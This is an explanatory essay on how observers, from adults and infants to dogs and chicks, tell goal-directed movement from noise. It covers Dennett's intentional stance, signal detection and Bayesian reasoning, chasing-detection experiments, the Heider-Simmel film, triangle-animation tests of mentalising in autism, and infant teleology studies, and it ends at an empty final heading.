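# How an observer tells purposeful behaviour from background noise

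## What an observer has to decide

People, other animals and a few machines act for purposes, but most things that move do not. An observer who sees only the movement has to judge what sort of thing produced it. Psychologists face this problem when they ask why viewers see moving shapes as alive, and philosophers face it when they ask what justifies talk of beliefs and goals. Game theorists face it when a partner's hostile move might have been accidental, and radio astronomers when a receiver picks up a signal that no known natural source explains. The evidence differs greatly between these fields, but the decision has much the same structure in all of them.

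Take a dot on a computer screen. It drifts, a little unsteadily, towards a second dot and comes to rest beside it. Many viewers would say that it "went over to" the second dot, and that phrase runs together three questions:

- Is anything here acting for a purpose?
- If so, for what purpose? Reaching the second dot, getting away from the edge of the screen and reaching the spot where the second dot happens to sit would all look the same so far.
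- What does the actor believe or feel? It might know that the second dot is there, or like it, or be about to attack it.

An observer has to decide separately whether behaviour has a purpose, what that purpose is, and whether whatever is behaving has feelings or beliefs. A stranger in a library who takes down book after book, checks the last page and puts it back is clearly after something, though a watcher may have no idea what. An observer can name a homing torpedo's purpose exactly without supposing that the torpedo feels anything. A sleeper has many beliefs, but the twitch of a sleeper's leg has no purpose.

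Working out what an actor believes, wants or feels is called mental-state reading, or theory of mind. The second term comes from a 1978 paper in which the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the paper led to much research on apes and children.

Behaviour is purposeful, or goal-directed, when it is best explained by the outcome it tends to bring about and when the means change with circumstances. Suppose one dot is moving towards another, and someone drags the second dot into a corner. If the first dot turns to follow, that is evidence of a purpose. If it carries on to the now empty spot, reaching the second dot was probably not its goal, though reaching the spot might have been.

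The words "tends to" matter, because purposeful behaviour can fail. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early attempt to define purpose from behaviour alone, describes a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth. The hand swings in widening arcs as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. An observer who looked only at the outcome would miss the purpose.

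### Chance, mechanism and agent

Before calling the dot an agent, the observer has to rule out at least two other explanations: that it moves at random, and that it moves in an orderly way without a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues discuss a device that fits each of the three explanations. A roulette wheel is designed to produce purposeless results. A clock runs in an orderly way, and its makers had a purpose in building it, but its hands are not heading for any final state. A target-seeking torpedo is heading for one, because it steers by the error between its course and the target.

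When a dot on a screen visits a second dot, the cause could be chance, a mechanism or an agent. If it was chance, each step was a random draw and the steps happened to add up to a visit. A mechanical explanation treats behaviour as fixed responses to inputs, without reference to a goal. For example, a program might carry the dot along a preset line that ends near the second dot. An agent might be a person steering the dot with a mouse. Noise is variation that doesn't depend on any goal of the suspected agent, and even a dot that a person steers will show some of it as jitter. Mechanical behaviour differs from noise because it can be perfectly regular.

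Rosenblueth and colleagues split active behaviour, meaning behaviour whose energy comes from the object itself, into "purposeful" and "purposeless (or random)". A clock, which they had called orderly, fits neither class well. They admit that each of their divisions singles out one feature and leaves "an amorphous remainder". An observer who uses the same two classes will tend to show that a movement is too regular for chance and wrongly conclude that it has a purpose. By that reasoning, clocks and tides would both count as purposeful, since both fail any reasonable test of randomness.

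Something that works by a mechanism can still have a purpose. The torpedo is made entirely of motors and circuits, but it differs from the clock in that describing its movements without mentioning the target would require listing a different manoeuvre for every path the target might take. A description that mentions the target needs only about one sentence.

An observer who watches only briefly can miss this difference. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that a snake may strike at a frog too fast to correct its movement by sight. Within a single strike, the snake behaves much like a released spring. The frog's position affects the strike only before it begins, so an observer would need to see several strikes at frogs in different places to tell that the snake was aiming.

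### Predicting a thing by treating it as an agent

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's material state and the laws of nature, for example to estimate from the height of a cliff when a dropped stone will land. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed, so a thermostat set to 20 degrees will turn the boiler off at 20 degrees. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The thermostat then "believes" that the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, so it will turn the boiler on.

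For a thermostat, the intentional stance is a roundabout way to reach a prediction that the design stance already gives. Dennett's main example was the chess computer, which even in 1971 had become too complicated for its own designers to predict from the program. An opponent does better to work out what a good move would be and expect that one. This method works whether or not the computer really has beliefs. Dennett wrote that the observer could equally call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. So the intentional stance uses the vocabulary of mental-state reading, but it mostly helps with the other two questions, whether there is a purpose and which one.

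An observer can take this stance towards anything, but doing so does not always add predictive power. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, and the stone at the cliff could likewise "want" to reach the ground. Dennett replies that the stance adds no predictive power here because the observer already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. How well the stance predicts is an objective matter, and Dennett later built this into an account of what makes a pattern real.

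The intentional stance can help a little even with things that few people would call agents, such as lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. The resulting advice, to make a better path more obvious to the lightning, was a sound way to protect a water pump.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test. He thinks talk of goals is justified when it unifies behaviours that otherwise have nothing special in common. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiological account of each would not show what they share. A thermostat has one input and one response, so the rule "on below 20 degrees, off above" describes its behaviour as fully as talk of wanting would. Rosenblueth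 and colleagues would count the thermostat as purposeful, since they require only that error relative to a goal controls the behaviour. Bennett's test seems more useful to an observer, who can look for the same outcome reached by different routes.

The word "intentional" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, and *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) gives "aboutness" as the closest thing to a synonym. A belief that rain is coming, a fear of dogs and a memory of lunch all have intentionality, though none is an intention. In psychology, as in ordinary speech, an intentional act is often just one done on purpose. Someone who knocks over a glass by accident may have beliefs about the glass, but did not knock it over intentionally. Dennett's stance takes its name from the philosophical sense, because the beliefs and desires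 it ascribes are about things. In 1971 he wrote the word with a capital I to keep the two senses apart.

### Evidence, thresholds and base rates

Evidence of an agent is usually uncertain, but the observer still has to decide whether one is present. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and research on the senses in the 1950s, describes such decisions. The vision scientist Michael Landy introduces it in *Signal Detection Theory* with the example of a person walking on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps and sees a vague outline. In the theory, the walker's brain combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number is higher on average when someone else is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so it is sometimes high when no one else is there.

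The observer therefore needs a threshold, the strength of evidence at which to start saying "someone is there". If someone is there, saying yes is a hit and saying no is a miss. If the street is empty, saying yes is a false alarm and saying no is a correct rejection. When the question is about purpose, a false alarm means seeing purpose where there is none, and a miss means overlooking purpose that is there. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

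How well an observer can tell the two situations apart is a separate matter, called sensitivity. The usual measure, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence in the two situations, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The psychologist John Wixted, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, shows why the separation matters with two imaginary people who take a test of memory for faces. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces from an earlier list and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also accepts 50% of the new ones. Both have a d′ of 2.0, but the second person says yes on much weaker evidence. That lowers their share of correct answers to 74%, against the first person's 84%, and makes their memory seem worse. In the same way, a viewer who sees life in nearly every moving dot may be just as sensitive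 as a viewer who rarely does.

The right threshold depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common agents are. In Landy's example, a walker expecting a friend can reasonably rely on the slightest hint, but the same hint should count for little on a road that hardly anyone uses. The threshold also depends on how bad a miss or a false alarm would be.

Bayes' rule says exactly how the base rate and the evidence combine. It is simplest in terms of odds. Write A for "an agent", N for "no agent" and x for the observation:

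$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(N \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid N)}$$

After an observation, the odds that an agent is present equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation if an agent is present, divided by its probability if there is only background noise.

Suppose a website shows 10,000 drifting dots. People steer 1% of them, a fixed program moves 9%, and the remaining 90% wander at random. The observer watches one dot drift to a second dot and stop beside it. With some invented but plausible rates, the numbers might look like this:

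| What moves the dot | Number of dots | Share that drift to a second dot and stop | Number that do so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| A fixed program | 900 | 40% | 360 |
| Chance | 9,000 | 0.4% | 36 |

Of the 9,900 dots that nobody steers, 396 behave this way, which is 4%. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 4%, or 20. Because the odds began at 1 to 99, multiplying by 20 brings them only to 20 to 99, or about 1 to 5. The probability that a person is steering the dot has risen from 1% to about 17%.

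Much depends on which rival explanation the observer considers. Against chance alone, the likelihood ratio is 200, and a standard significance test would easily reject chance. The test would be right, since only 36 of the 476 dots that behave this way are wandering at random and most of the rest run on the program.

Even an observer who discriminates well has this trouble. One who says "agent" every time a dot does this has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, which gives a d′ of about 2.6, better than either person in the face test. Yet about five in six of that observer's "agent" reports are wrong. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, an observer at this base rate should say "agent" only when the likelihood ratio is above 99. People may find this difficult. Landy cites work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues as evidence that human observers choose their thresholds badly when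 the base rate is far from one half.

It often helps to take logarithms of the odds, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the example, the observer starts at −4.6 nats, gains 3.0 from the likelihood ratio of 20, and ends at −1.6. The observer would need 4.6 nats of evidence in total to reach even odds, and about 7.5 to reach 95% confidence.

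The likelihoods for a new observation have to take account of the earlier ones, though, so an observer who sees the same dot drift over a second time would be wrong to simply add another 3.0. A program that has carried the dot to its neighbour once will probably do it again, and so will a person who wants to get there. The second visit is therefore strong evidence against chance, but it does little to distinguish the program from the person.

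## A disc that chases another among randomly moving discs

Psychologists use a search task to study how people tell purposeful movement from random movement. A viewer watches identical discs, most of which wander at random. One disc, the "wolf", may keep heading for another, the "sheep", and the viewer has to say whether there is a wolf and, if so, which disc it is. In another version, the viewer steers the sheep and tries not to get caught, which is hard without knowing which disc to avoid.

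A program usually controls the wolf. It repeatedly checks where the sheep is and turns the wolf that way instead of moving it along a preset path, so the wolf is purposeful in the same sense as a homing torpedo. The task tests whether viewers can pick out such movement from noise.

### Why researchers moved away from ratings

Researchers used to show people one or two moving shapes and ask how alive they looked. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023) reviews the cues they found. The best known is self-propulsion, in which a shape starts to move or changes its motion with no visible outside cause. Shapes also look alive when they suddenly change speed and direction, or when their long axis stays in line with their path. People judge rising dots to be alive more often than falling dots that move at the same speed.

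Most of these cues suggest an inner source of energy, which an object can have without moving towards a goal. In *Perception of animate motion in dogs*, Abdai (2025) therefore distinguishes animacy, meaning lifelike features such as self-propulsion, from agency, which involves some control over one's actions, as in movement towards a goal. Chasing usually involves both animacy and agency.

*Pursuit tracks chase* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2015) repeats the objection that people asked to rate how alive a shape looks will give a plausible number even if nothing looks alive to them. They may also reason their way to a rating. Someone who sees a triangle turn sharply can think "animals do that" and give it a 6 out of 7 without any impression of life. Parovel notes that neither ratings nor free descriptions can separate automatic visual processing from this sort of reasoning.

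The search task has a right answer, so researchers can count hits and false alarms, and a viewer gains nothing by calling everything alive. But a viewer might find the chasing disc without seeing it as alive or as having a goal.

### How directly the wolf has to head for the sheep

Gao, Newman and Scholl introduced this approach in *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009). They varied what they called chasing subtlety, the largest angle by which the wolf's heading could stray from a direct course to the sheep. At 0 degrees the wolf always headed straight for the sheep, while at 30 degrees its heading could stray by up to 30 degrees to either side. Viewers grew less accurate as the angle increased from 0 degrees. Parovel reports that they could not detect the chase above 30 degrees, even when the wolf was still doing a good deal of chasing.

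If the wolf's headings are spread evenly up to an angle θ on each side of the direction to a stationary sheep, it closes in at an average of (sin θ)/θ of its full speed, with θ in radians. A disc that moves at random has a heading inside the same range a fraction θ/180 of the time, with θ in degrees. Each heading inside the range therefore favours "wolf" over "random disc" by a likelihood ratio of 180/θ.

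| Largest deviation | Average speed towards the sheep | Likelihood ratio per heading | Evidence in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 95% of full speed | 6 | 1.8 |
| 60° | 83% | 3 | 1.1 |
| 90° | 64% | 2 | 0.7 |

So a 60-degree wolf is still an effective hunter, and its movements provide plenty of evidence that it is chasing. Ten independent headings inside the range would multiply the odds that a disc is chasing by about 59,000, and a disc that changes direction several times a second would supply them within a few seconds. An observer who knew the range and could measure every heading would rarely miss such a wolf. People miss it because they can't watch every disc at once, they measure angles only roughly, and they may expect a chase to look more direct.

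The limit also depends on the task. In *Model Predictions and Implications for Chasing Subtlety*, Kon, Khemlani and colleagues (2025) told viewers that only a red circle could be the chaser and showed it with either one or five other circles. They analysed answers from 97 people, compared with 12 to 22 in earlier studies of chasing subtlety. Viewers detected nearly all chases at 30 degrees, and accuracy dropped only at 60. Correct answers took about 0.4 seconds longer at 30 degrees than at 0, and about 1.2 seconds longer at 60. The 30-degree limit found in 2009 therefore seems to come more from the difficulty of finding the chaser than from a fixed idea of what counts as a chase.

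Gao and Scholl later interrupted the chase. Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022), in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, report that pauses in the chase did not impair detection, but performance fell quickly when random movement filled the same gaps. This makes sense if viewers are weighing evidence, because random movement gives them a reason to think the disc was never chasing, while a pause gives them little reason to change their minds.

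### Which way the shapes point

Discs have no front, but most animals face the way they are going. When researchers replaced the discs with darts, viewers quickly spotted the chaser (the "wolf") if it pointed at the dart it was chasing (the "sheep"), and did much worse if it pointed elsewhere.

Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) found that pointing alone could suggest a hunt. Their darts moved in random directions but stayed turned towards one disc, and they seemed to be interacting with it. This wolfpack effect is a false alarm, because the darts' movements had nothing to do with the disc. According to Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings but not detection*, viewers also had more trouble detecting a real chase when the darts pointed at an object that was irrelevant to the task. The dart that really is hunting stands out less when every dart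 seems to be hunting. Kawabe also reports that two red dots resembling eyes worked in much the same way as a dart's point.

Kawabe then tested whether a shape's apparent gaze affects both ratings and detection. In an online experiment, 187 people watched a single triangle with two dots that looked like eyes. One group rated how much it resembled a live animal, and the other rated how intentionally it seemed to move. Ratings were highest for triangles that travelled tip first when the eyes were near the tip, and edge first when the eyes were near the flat edge. So the ratings depended mainly on whether the triangle seemed to be looking where it was going.

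In the detection experiment, 22 people watched three-second clips of a green disc among eight triangles and said whether one of the triangles was chasing it. Performance was not worst when all the triangles seemed to look at the disc, although it should have been if apparent gaze affected detection. Eyes near the tip made viewers slightly less sensitive and slightly more reluctant to report a chase, whichever way the triangles faced. Kawabe concludes that people reach the higher ratings by reasoning about eyes and bodies, and that apparent gaze does not change how they see the chase.

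That conclusion seems reasonable for the ratings, but the detection result needs some caution. The direction the triangles pointed made no difference either, so the experiment did not reproduce the wolfpack effect, and with 22 viewers it could reliably detect only a large effect. The chase was also unusual, because the chasing triangle followed the disc's path with a delay of 1.5 seconds and never steered towards the disc's current position. At the speed used, the delay put the triangle almost 10 centimetres behind, in a square 14 centimetres wide. Apparent gaze might matter more when the wolf heads for its prey.

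### Wolves that hunt in other ways

A real predator may cut off its prey or lie in wait. Ji, Ward and Green (2023), in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, therefore recorded games in which one person steered the sheep and either a program or a second person steered the wolf. The 81 viewers who watched the recordings had to pick the wolf from 20 white discs, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. They identified the program, which headed straight for the sheep, 46% of the time. They identified the human wolf only 27% of the time, although the human wolves nearly always caught the sheep eventually.

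So viewers found the disc with a human purpose behind it harder to recognise. To find out why, Ji and colleagues programmed a wolf to chase a sheep using three different strategies. The sheep circled the edge of the screen at 1.5 times the wolf's speed. They showed 42 new viewers clips of the chases, each ending before the wolf caught the sheep.

| What the wolf does | How often it catches the sheep in simulations | How easily viewers identify it |
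| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads for where the sheep is | 37.6% | Most easily |
| Heads for where the sheep will be | 84.9% | Less easily |
| Copies the sheep's movements | 99.4% | Least easily |

Viewers did best with the wolf that headed straight for the sheep, although it was the least successful hunter. It often missed because the faster sheep slipped past it. The copying wolf did well because it could trap the sheep against the walls of the screen, but until then it kept a roughly constant distance and sometimes moved away from the sheep. In pilot work, people playing the wolf often went somewhere and waited for the sheep to come to them, which is clearly purposeful but looks very little like a chase.

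Viewers still beat chance with all three strategies. However, they may have recognised only the direct pursuit, since the intercepting and copying wolves both headed straight for the sheep once they came close. If so, the result doesn't show that viewers recognised one outcome pursued by different routes, which would meet Jonathan Bennett's test for talk of goals.

Viewers found every strategy harder to spot with 19 distractors than with 10, and the lower odds of a lucky guess would explain only part of the difference. Meyerhoff, Huff and Schwan (2013), in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, had likewise found that chases do not "pop out" of a display, so finding one takes effort. When they added objects, the time viewers needed to find a chase grew twice as fast as the time needed to find identically coloured objects.

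### Infants, dogs and newly hatched chicks

Infants and animals can't rate what they see, so researchers measure what they look at or approach. Parovel reports that newborn babies distinguish a self-propelled object from one that is not, but only if they can see it start to move. Domestic chicks prefer self-propelled objects to objects that a collision sets in motion, and objects that change speed to objects that do not. Chicks are especially informative because they can walk and choose soon after hatching, before they have seen anything else move.

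The evidence that chicks recognise chasing is weaker. When Lemaire, Vallortigara and colleagues tested chicks with no visual experience, the chicks did not prefer pairs of objects whose movements were linked in space, though they did prefer objects whose timing was unpredictable. Nobody yet knows whether any animal can detect a chase without experience. Human infants may be sensitive to chasing, but Frankenhuis (2013) pointed out that nobody knew whether they respond to the arrangement of the two shapes or to features of each shape alone.

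Dogs can tell chasing from independent movement. In several experiments, dogs saw a chase on one side of a screen and two independently moving shapes on the other, and soon turned to the independent shapes. Human adults and five-month-old infants do the same. Researchers usually explain this by saying that viewers quickly recognise the chase and move on to the pattern they haven't yet worked out. That may be right, but if dogs had looked longer at the chase, researchers could have taken that as recognition too. An early study did find that dogs paid more attention to the chase. Abdai acknowledges that dogs might be responding to something else about the display, such as how predictable it is.

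An experiment with robots is somewhat more convincing. Dogs watched unfamiliar robots move, some in a chase and others independently. They then approached the robots from the chase sooner and were quicker to grab a ball attached to them. The dogs seem to have treated these robots as possible playmates, but the experiment does not show which feature of the movement led them to do so. Cats also distinguish chasing from independent movement on a screen, but they react differently from dogs.

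### A purpose, or a pattern that goes with it

When a wolf chases a sheep, their paths are related, because the wolf turns when the sheep turns. Viewers could be detecting only this relation. To test this, Ji and colleagues added a disc that chased the sheep's mirror image. Its movements depended on the sheep's as closely as the wolf's did, but did not bring it to the sheep. Viewers who failed to pick the wolf chose this disc in only 0.55% of cases, compared with the 5% to 9% expected from random guessing.

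This rules out correlation in the broad statistical sense, but the mirror-chasing disc also differed from the wolf by nearly always staying far from the sheep. Ji and colleagues themselves suggest that closeness is an important cue, and a viewer who just looked for a disc near the sheep would not have picked the mirror-chasing disc either. Meyerhoff, Schwan and Huff (2014) had already proposed a rival account of this kind in *Interobject spacing explains the attentional bias toward interacting objects*.

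In another experiment, Ji and colleagues left the wolf's movements unchanged but made the sheep invisible. Viewers then picked out the wolf no better than chance. But each distractor in that experiment was also chasing its own invisible sheep rather than moving at random, so every disc was goal-directed. Viewers could find the wolf only when they could see the sheep it was chasing. They may have been identifying which disc was chasing the visible sheep, without being able to tell whether a disc was chasing anything at all.

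Kon and colleagues built a computer model that does the task without using the concept of a goal. The model tracks the red circle, projects its path from its recent motion and scans that path for other circles. Each time it finds a circle, it adds one to that circle's count. If a count reaches a threshold, typically five or six, the model classifies the red circle as chasing that circle. If no count reaches the threshold in time, its output is "no chase".

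The researchers registered the model's predictions before they collected data. Across conditions, the predictions correlated with viewers' accuracy at 0.68 for detecting a chase and 0.99 for picking its target, and with response times at 0.72. But the model wrongly predicted that chases at 60 degrees would be harder to detect with two circles on the screen than with six, when in fact people found them harder to detect with six. People were also much quicker than the model to decide correctly that there was no chase. And because the model projects paths from motion alone, it cannot explain why it matters which way a dart points.

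Even so, viewers seem able to do much of this task without thinking about the wolf's goal. Their judgement can still be sound, because a path that keeps pointing at the same moving object is good evidence of a goal, and this is the evidence the model counts. The model would work less well for a wolf that hides, waits or takes a detour, which people also tend to miss.

Viewers may also learn during the experiment what to look for. Šimkovic and Träuble tracked the eyes of four people as they searched for a chasing pair among 14 rings, with regular feedback on their accuracy. One made 12 false alarms in her first 25 trials. She reported a chase when one ring merely approached another, and again when two rings moved almost in parallel. All four eventually looked for two rings moving one behind the other, about 3 centimetres apart. The program usually spaced the chaser and its target this way,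 because in nine trials out of ten it kept them at least about 2.6 centimetres apart. In the remaining trials the chaser could close in completely, and viewers were slower and less accurate at finding it.

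## Films of moving triangles: seeing a purpose and reading a mind

In the chase experiments, viewers only had to find a disc that was chasing another disc. With a film that has a plot, viewers can also ask what goals the shapes have and what they think or feel. Heider and Simmel made the best-known film of this kind, which lasts about two and a half minutes, for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They moved a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door.

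The two triangles fight near the rectangle, or "house", while the disc slips inside. The large triangle goes in and chases the disc until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. The small triangle and the disc then shut the large triangle in. It opens the door and chases them twice round the house. After they leave, it batters the walls until they break. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated to follow.

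They asked 34 female undergraduates to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the triangle "he" and wrote that it broke out after "finding no opening". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story.

A second group of 36 viewers was told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers add no evidence that people do this unprompted, but they do show where viewers agree. All 36 reported a fight, 33 wrote that the disc went into the house out of fear or for shelter, and 34 wrote that the large triangle broke the house out of anger or frustration. They mostly agreed, then, about feelings as well as goals, but they disagreed about what had started the fight. Half described two men fighting over a woman, 11 blamed the large triangle for being a bully, and one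 saw an angry mother punishing her two children for coming home late.

A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more and included an escape from an executioner and a married couple's quarrel over a child. In this version the large triangle moves round the house ahead of the other two shapes. Of the nine viewers who made clear who was causing this movement, four thought the pair were chasing the triangle and five thought the triangle was leading them, for example to show them a house it hoped to sell. Heider and Simmel concluded that an observer cannot infer a motive from a movement alone. A disc that enters a house may be hiding, looking for something or being pushed, and only the events before and after help the observer decide which.

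The viewers knew that they were watching a film, and they were working out what it depicted. Every story about persons was still a false alarm in one sense, because the cardboard shapes had no desires. Heider and Simmel asked which features of the film led to an interpretation, not whose interpretation was correct. Psychologists who later turned such films into a test had to decide which answers were right.

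### Films that separate goals from thoughts

Uta Frith, Francesca Happé and their colleagues developed a test in which a large red triangle and a small blue one appear in three kinds of clip. In the random clips, the triangles drift and bounce like billiard balls. In the goal-directed clips, they interact physically, for example when one chases, fights or leads the other. In the mentalising clips, one triangle acts as if to change what the other thinks or feels, by coaxing, surprising, mocking or seducing it.

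Viewers usually describe what is happening in their own words, and researchers rate how well the description fits the intended story. For the coaxing clip, a good answer was that the big triangle was trying to make the little one go out, but the little one didn't want to. A viewer who thought the triangles were angry and fighting got a low rating. That viewer had seen a purpose and even mentioned a feeling, but missed the attempt to persuade.

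Castelli and colleagues (2000), in *Movement and Mind*, scanned the brains of six healthy adults while they watched such films. Four areas were more active when viewers attributed mental states than when they described simple actions:

- the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead
- the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain's side, including part of a groove called the superior temporal sulcus
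- the base and tips of the temporal lobes
- part of the visual cortex

Six people is a very small sample, and the films differed in how the triangles moved as well as in what they seemed to think, which may explain the activity in the visual cortex. But the main result has held up. Moessnang, Baumeister and colleagues (2020), in *Social brain activation during mentalizing in a large autism cohort*, scanned 394 people aged 6 to 30 and found robust responses in most of the same areas. The responses were weakest for random clips, stronger for goal-directed clips and strongest for mentalising clips.

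### What happened to the finding about autism

Many psychologists have thought that autistic people have a specific difficulty reading minds. If so, they should do worse than others on the mentalising clips and about as well on the rest. A 2002 study by Castelli's group seemed to confirm this in ten autistic adults and ten controls. The groups' scores on the mentalising clips differed by 5.75 standard deviations, so they would hardly have overlapped.

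Later studies found nothing like it. Wilson's (2021) *Do animated triangles reveal a marked difficulty among autistic people* combined 33 papers covering 1,530 autistic and 1,569 non-autistic people. The last column of the table below assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Kind of clip | Average gap, in standard deviations | Share of non-autistic viewers whom the average autistic viewer outscores |
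| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.35 | 36% |
| Goal-directed | 0.35 | 36% |
| Mentalising | 0.62 | 27% |

Autistic viewers scored lower even on clips with no thoughts to read, but the gap was 0.27 larger on the mentalising clips. Smaller studies tended to report larger gaps, which suggests that small studies that found small gaps often went unpublished. Allowing for this, Wilson's figures imply gaps of roughly 0.2 for the goal-directed clips and 0.4 for the mentalising ones.

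The weaker brain responses that Castelli's group had found in the ten autistic adults also failed to replicate. Moessnang and colleagues compared 205 autistic with 189 non-autistic people and found no difference in the social areas of the brain. The autistic viewers sorted the clips into the three kinds correctly 81% of the time and the others 83%, which was not a reliable difference. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* (Dufour, Redcay and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar result for a different task, in which 31 autistic and 462 non-autistic adults read stories about people with mistaken beliefs.

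Travis LaCroix argued in 2026 that psychologists should give up the hypothesis that autistic people have a disability in theory of mind. A reply, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, objects that his argument ignores many meta-analyses that support the hypothesis. Wilson acknowledges that some of these found much larger gaps than studies using the triangle films did, but notes that they did not control for other abilities, as the triangle studies do with random and goal-directed clips.

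The right answer for a clip is not always clear. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* describes an analysis of 1,049 non-autistic adults who each watched ten of these clips. Researchers had labelled five as social and five as not. Viewers agreed almost unanimously about some clips but were divided over others, including one with a fish and what looked like a fishing line.

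Viewers' scores may also depend on how the animators move. In an earlier British study, Edey and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic adults make triangle films and then interpret each other's. The autistic group moved the triangles more jerkily, and non-autistic viewers had trouble with those films, much as autistic viewers did with films by non-autistic people. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan. Non-autistic British viewers again did worse with films by autistic people, but Japanese viewers did not. So a low score on the original test may partly mean that the viewer would have acted out "coaxing" differently from the animator. As in Wilson's analysis, the differences appeared for plain actions as well as for mental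 states.

### A disc that jumps over an obstacle

Infants can't describe a film, so it is harder to tell how they interpret one than how adults do. Surian and Geraci write that adults readily attribute thoughts to bare shapes, whereas young infants can reason about a shape's goals but may not attribute thoughts to it.

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) reported the central experiment in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Infants repeatedly watched a small disc approach a large one by jumping over a block between them. The height of the block varied, and the disc always took close to the shortest path over it. Once the infants had grown used to this, the researchers removed the block and showed two new scenes. In one, the small disc jumped as before, over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large disc.

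Infants usually look longer at something they find new or unexpected. The jump was familiar and the straight path was new, so infants who had only taken in the movement should have looked longer at the straight path. Instead, the infants looked longer at the jump. This is what we would expect if they thought the small disc was trying to reach the large one, because the jump had become a pointless detour.

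A second group had seen the same jumps from the start with no block in the way, and looked equally long at both scenes. So infants don't simply find jumping discs more interesting. The first group also hadn't learned a rule about what the disc does when its path is clear, since they had never seen that happen. Nine-month-olds later gave the same result.

In another experiment by Gergely's group, infants saw an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants who had seen her do this with her hands free used their own foreheads, while most who had seen her holding a blanket around herself used their hands. They seem to have inferred that a person with free hands must have had some reason to use her head. The experiment measures what infants do, so it doesn't depend on interpreting how long they look.

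The title of the 1995 paper credits infants with Dennett's intentional stance, which explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, who co-wrote it, soon made a more modest claim. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers to an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to the chicken's state of mind. Csibra and Gergely think that one-year-olds use only the first kind of explanation, which they call the teleological stance.

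It relates an action, a goal state and the physical constraints of the situation. According to their principle of rational action, a goal explains an action if the action is the most efficient way the constraints allow to reach that goal. An observer who knows two of the three can work out the third. In the disc experiment, infants used the goal and the new constraints to predict the action. Wagner and Carey, in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, found that infants can also work out where a movement was probably heading.

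On this view, infants can attribute a goal to something without first deciding that it is an agent. *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) contrasts this with two rival theories. In one, infants attribute goals only to things they have already classed as human, and in the other, only to things they have already classed as self-propelled. An experiment by Amanda Woodward can be read as support for the first rival. Infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys. After the toys changed places, six- and nine-month-olds looked longer if the hand went to the old place for the other toy, but not if a rod or a mechanical claw did so. In later studies, infants attributed goals to a self-propelled box, and to a wooden rod once its movements showed more signs of purpose. Biro and colleagues conclude from their own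 experiments that infants do not at first limit goals to self-propelled things, but soon come to expect goals and self-propulsion to go together.

Other psychologists think infants attribute much more than goals. Beier and Carey (2013) write that infants under two reason about what others attend to and perceive, and even about what they know. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which an object changes place while a person isn't looking. Infants then seem to expect the person to search in the old place, as if they understood that the person had a false belief.

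Zawidzki replies that these infants have an enhanced teleological stance and need no concept of belief. They might, for example, link a person with the situation as the person last saw it, without thinking of the person as representing it wrongly. It is hard to say what experiment would distinguish this from a simple concept of belief, since both predict the same search. Schuster and colleagues also note some doubt about the reliability of such tasks, which test mind-reading without asking about it.

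### Running a planner backwards

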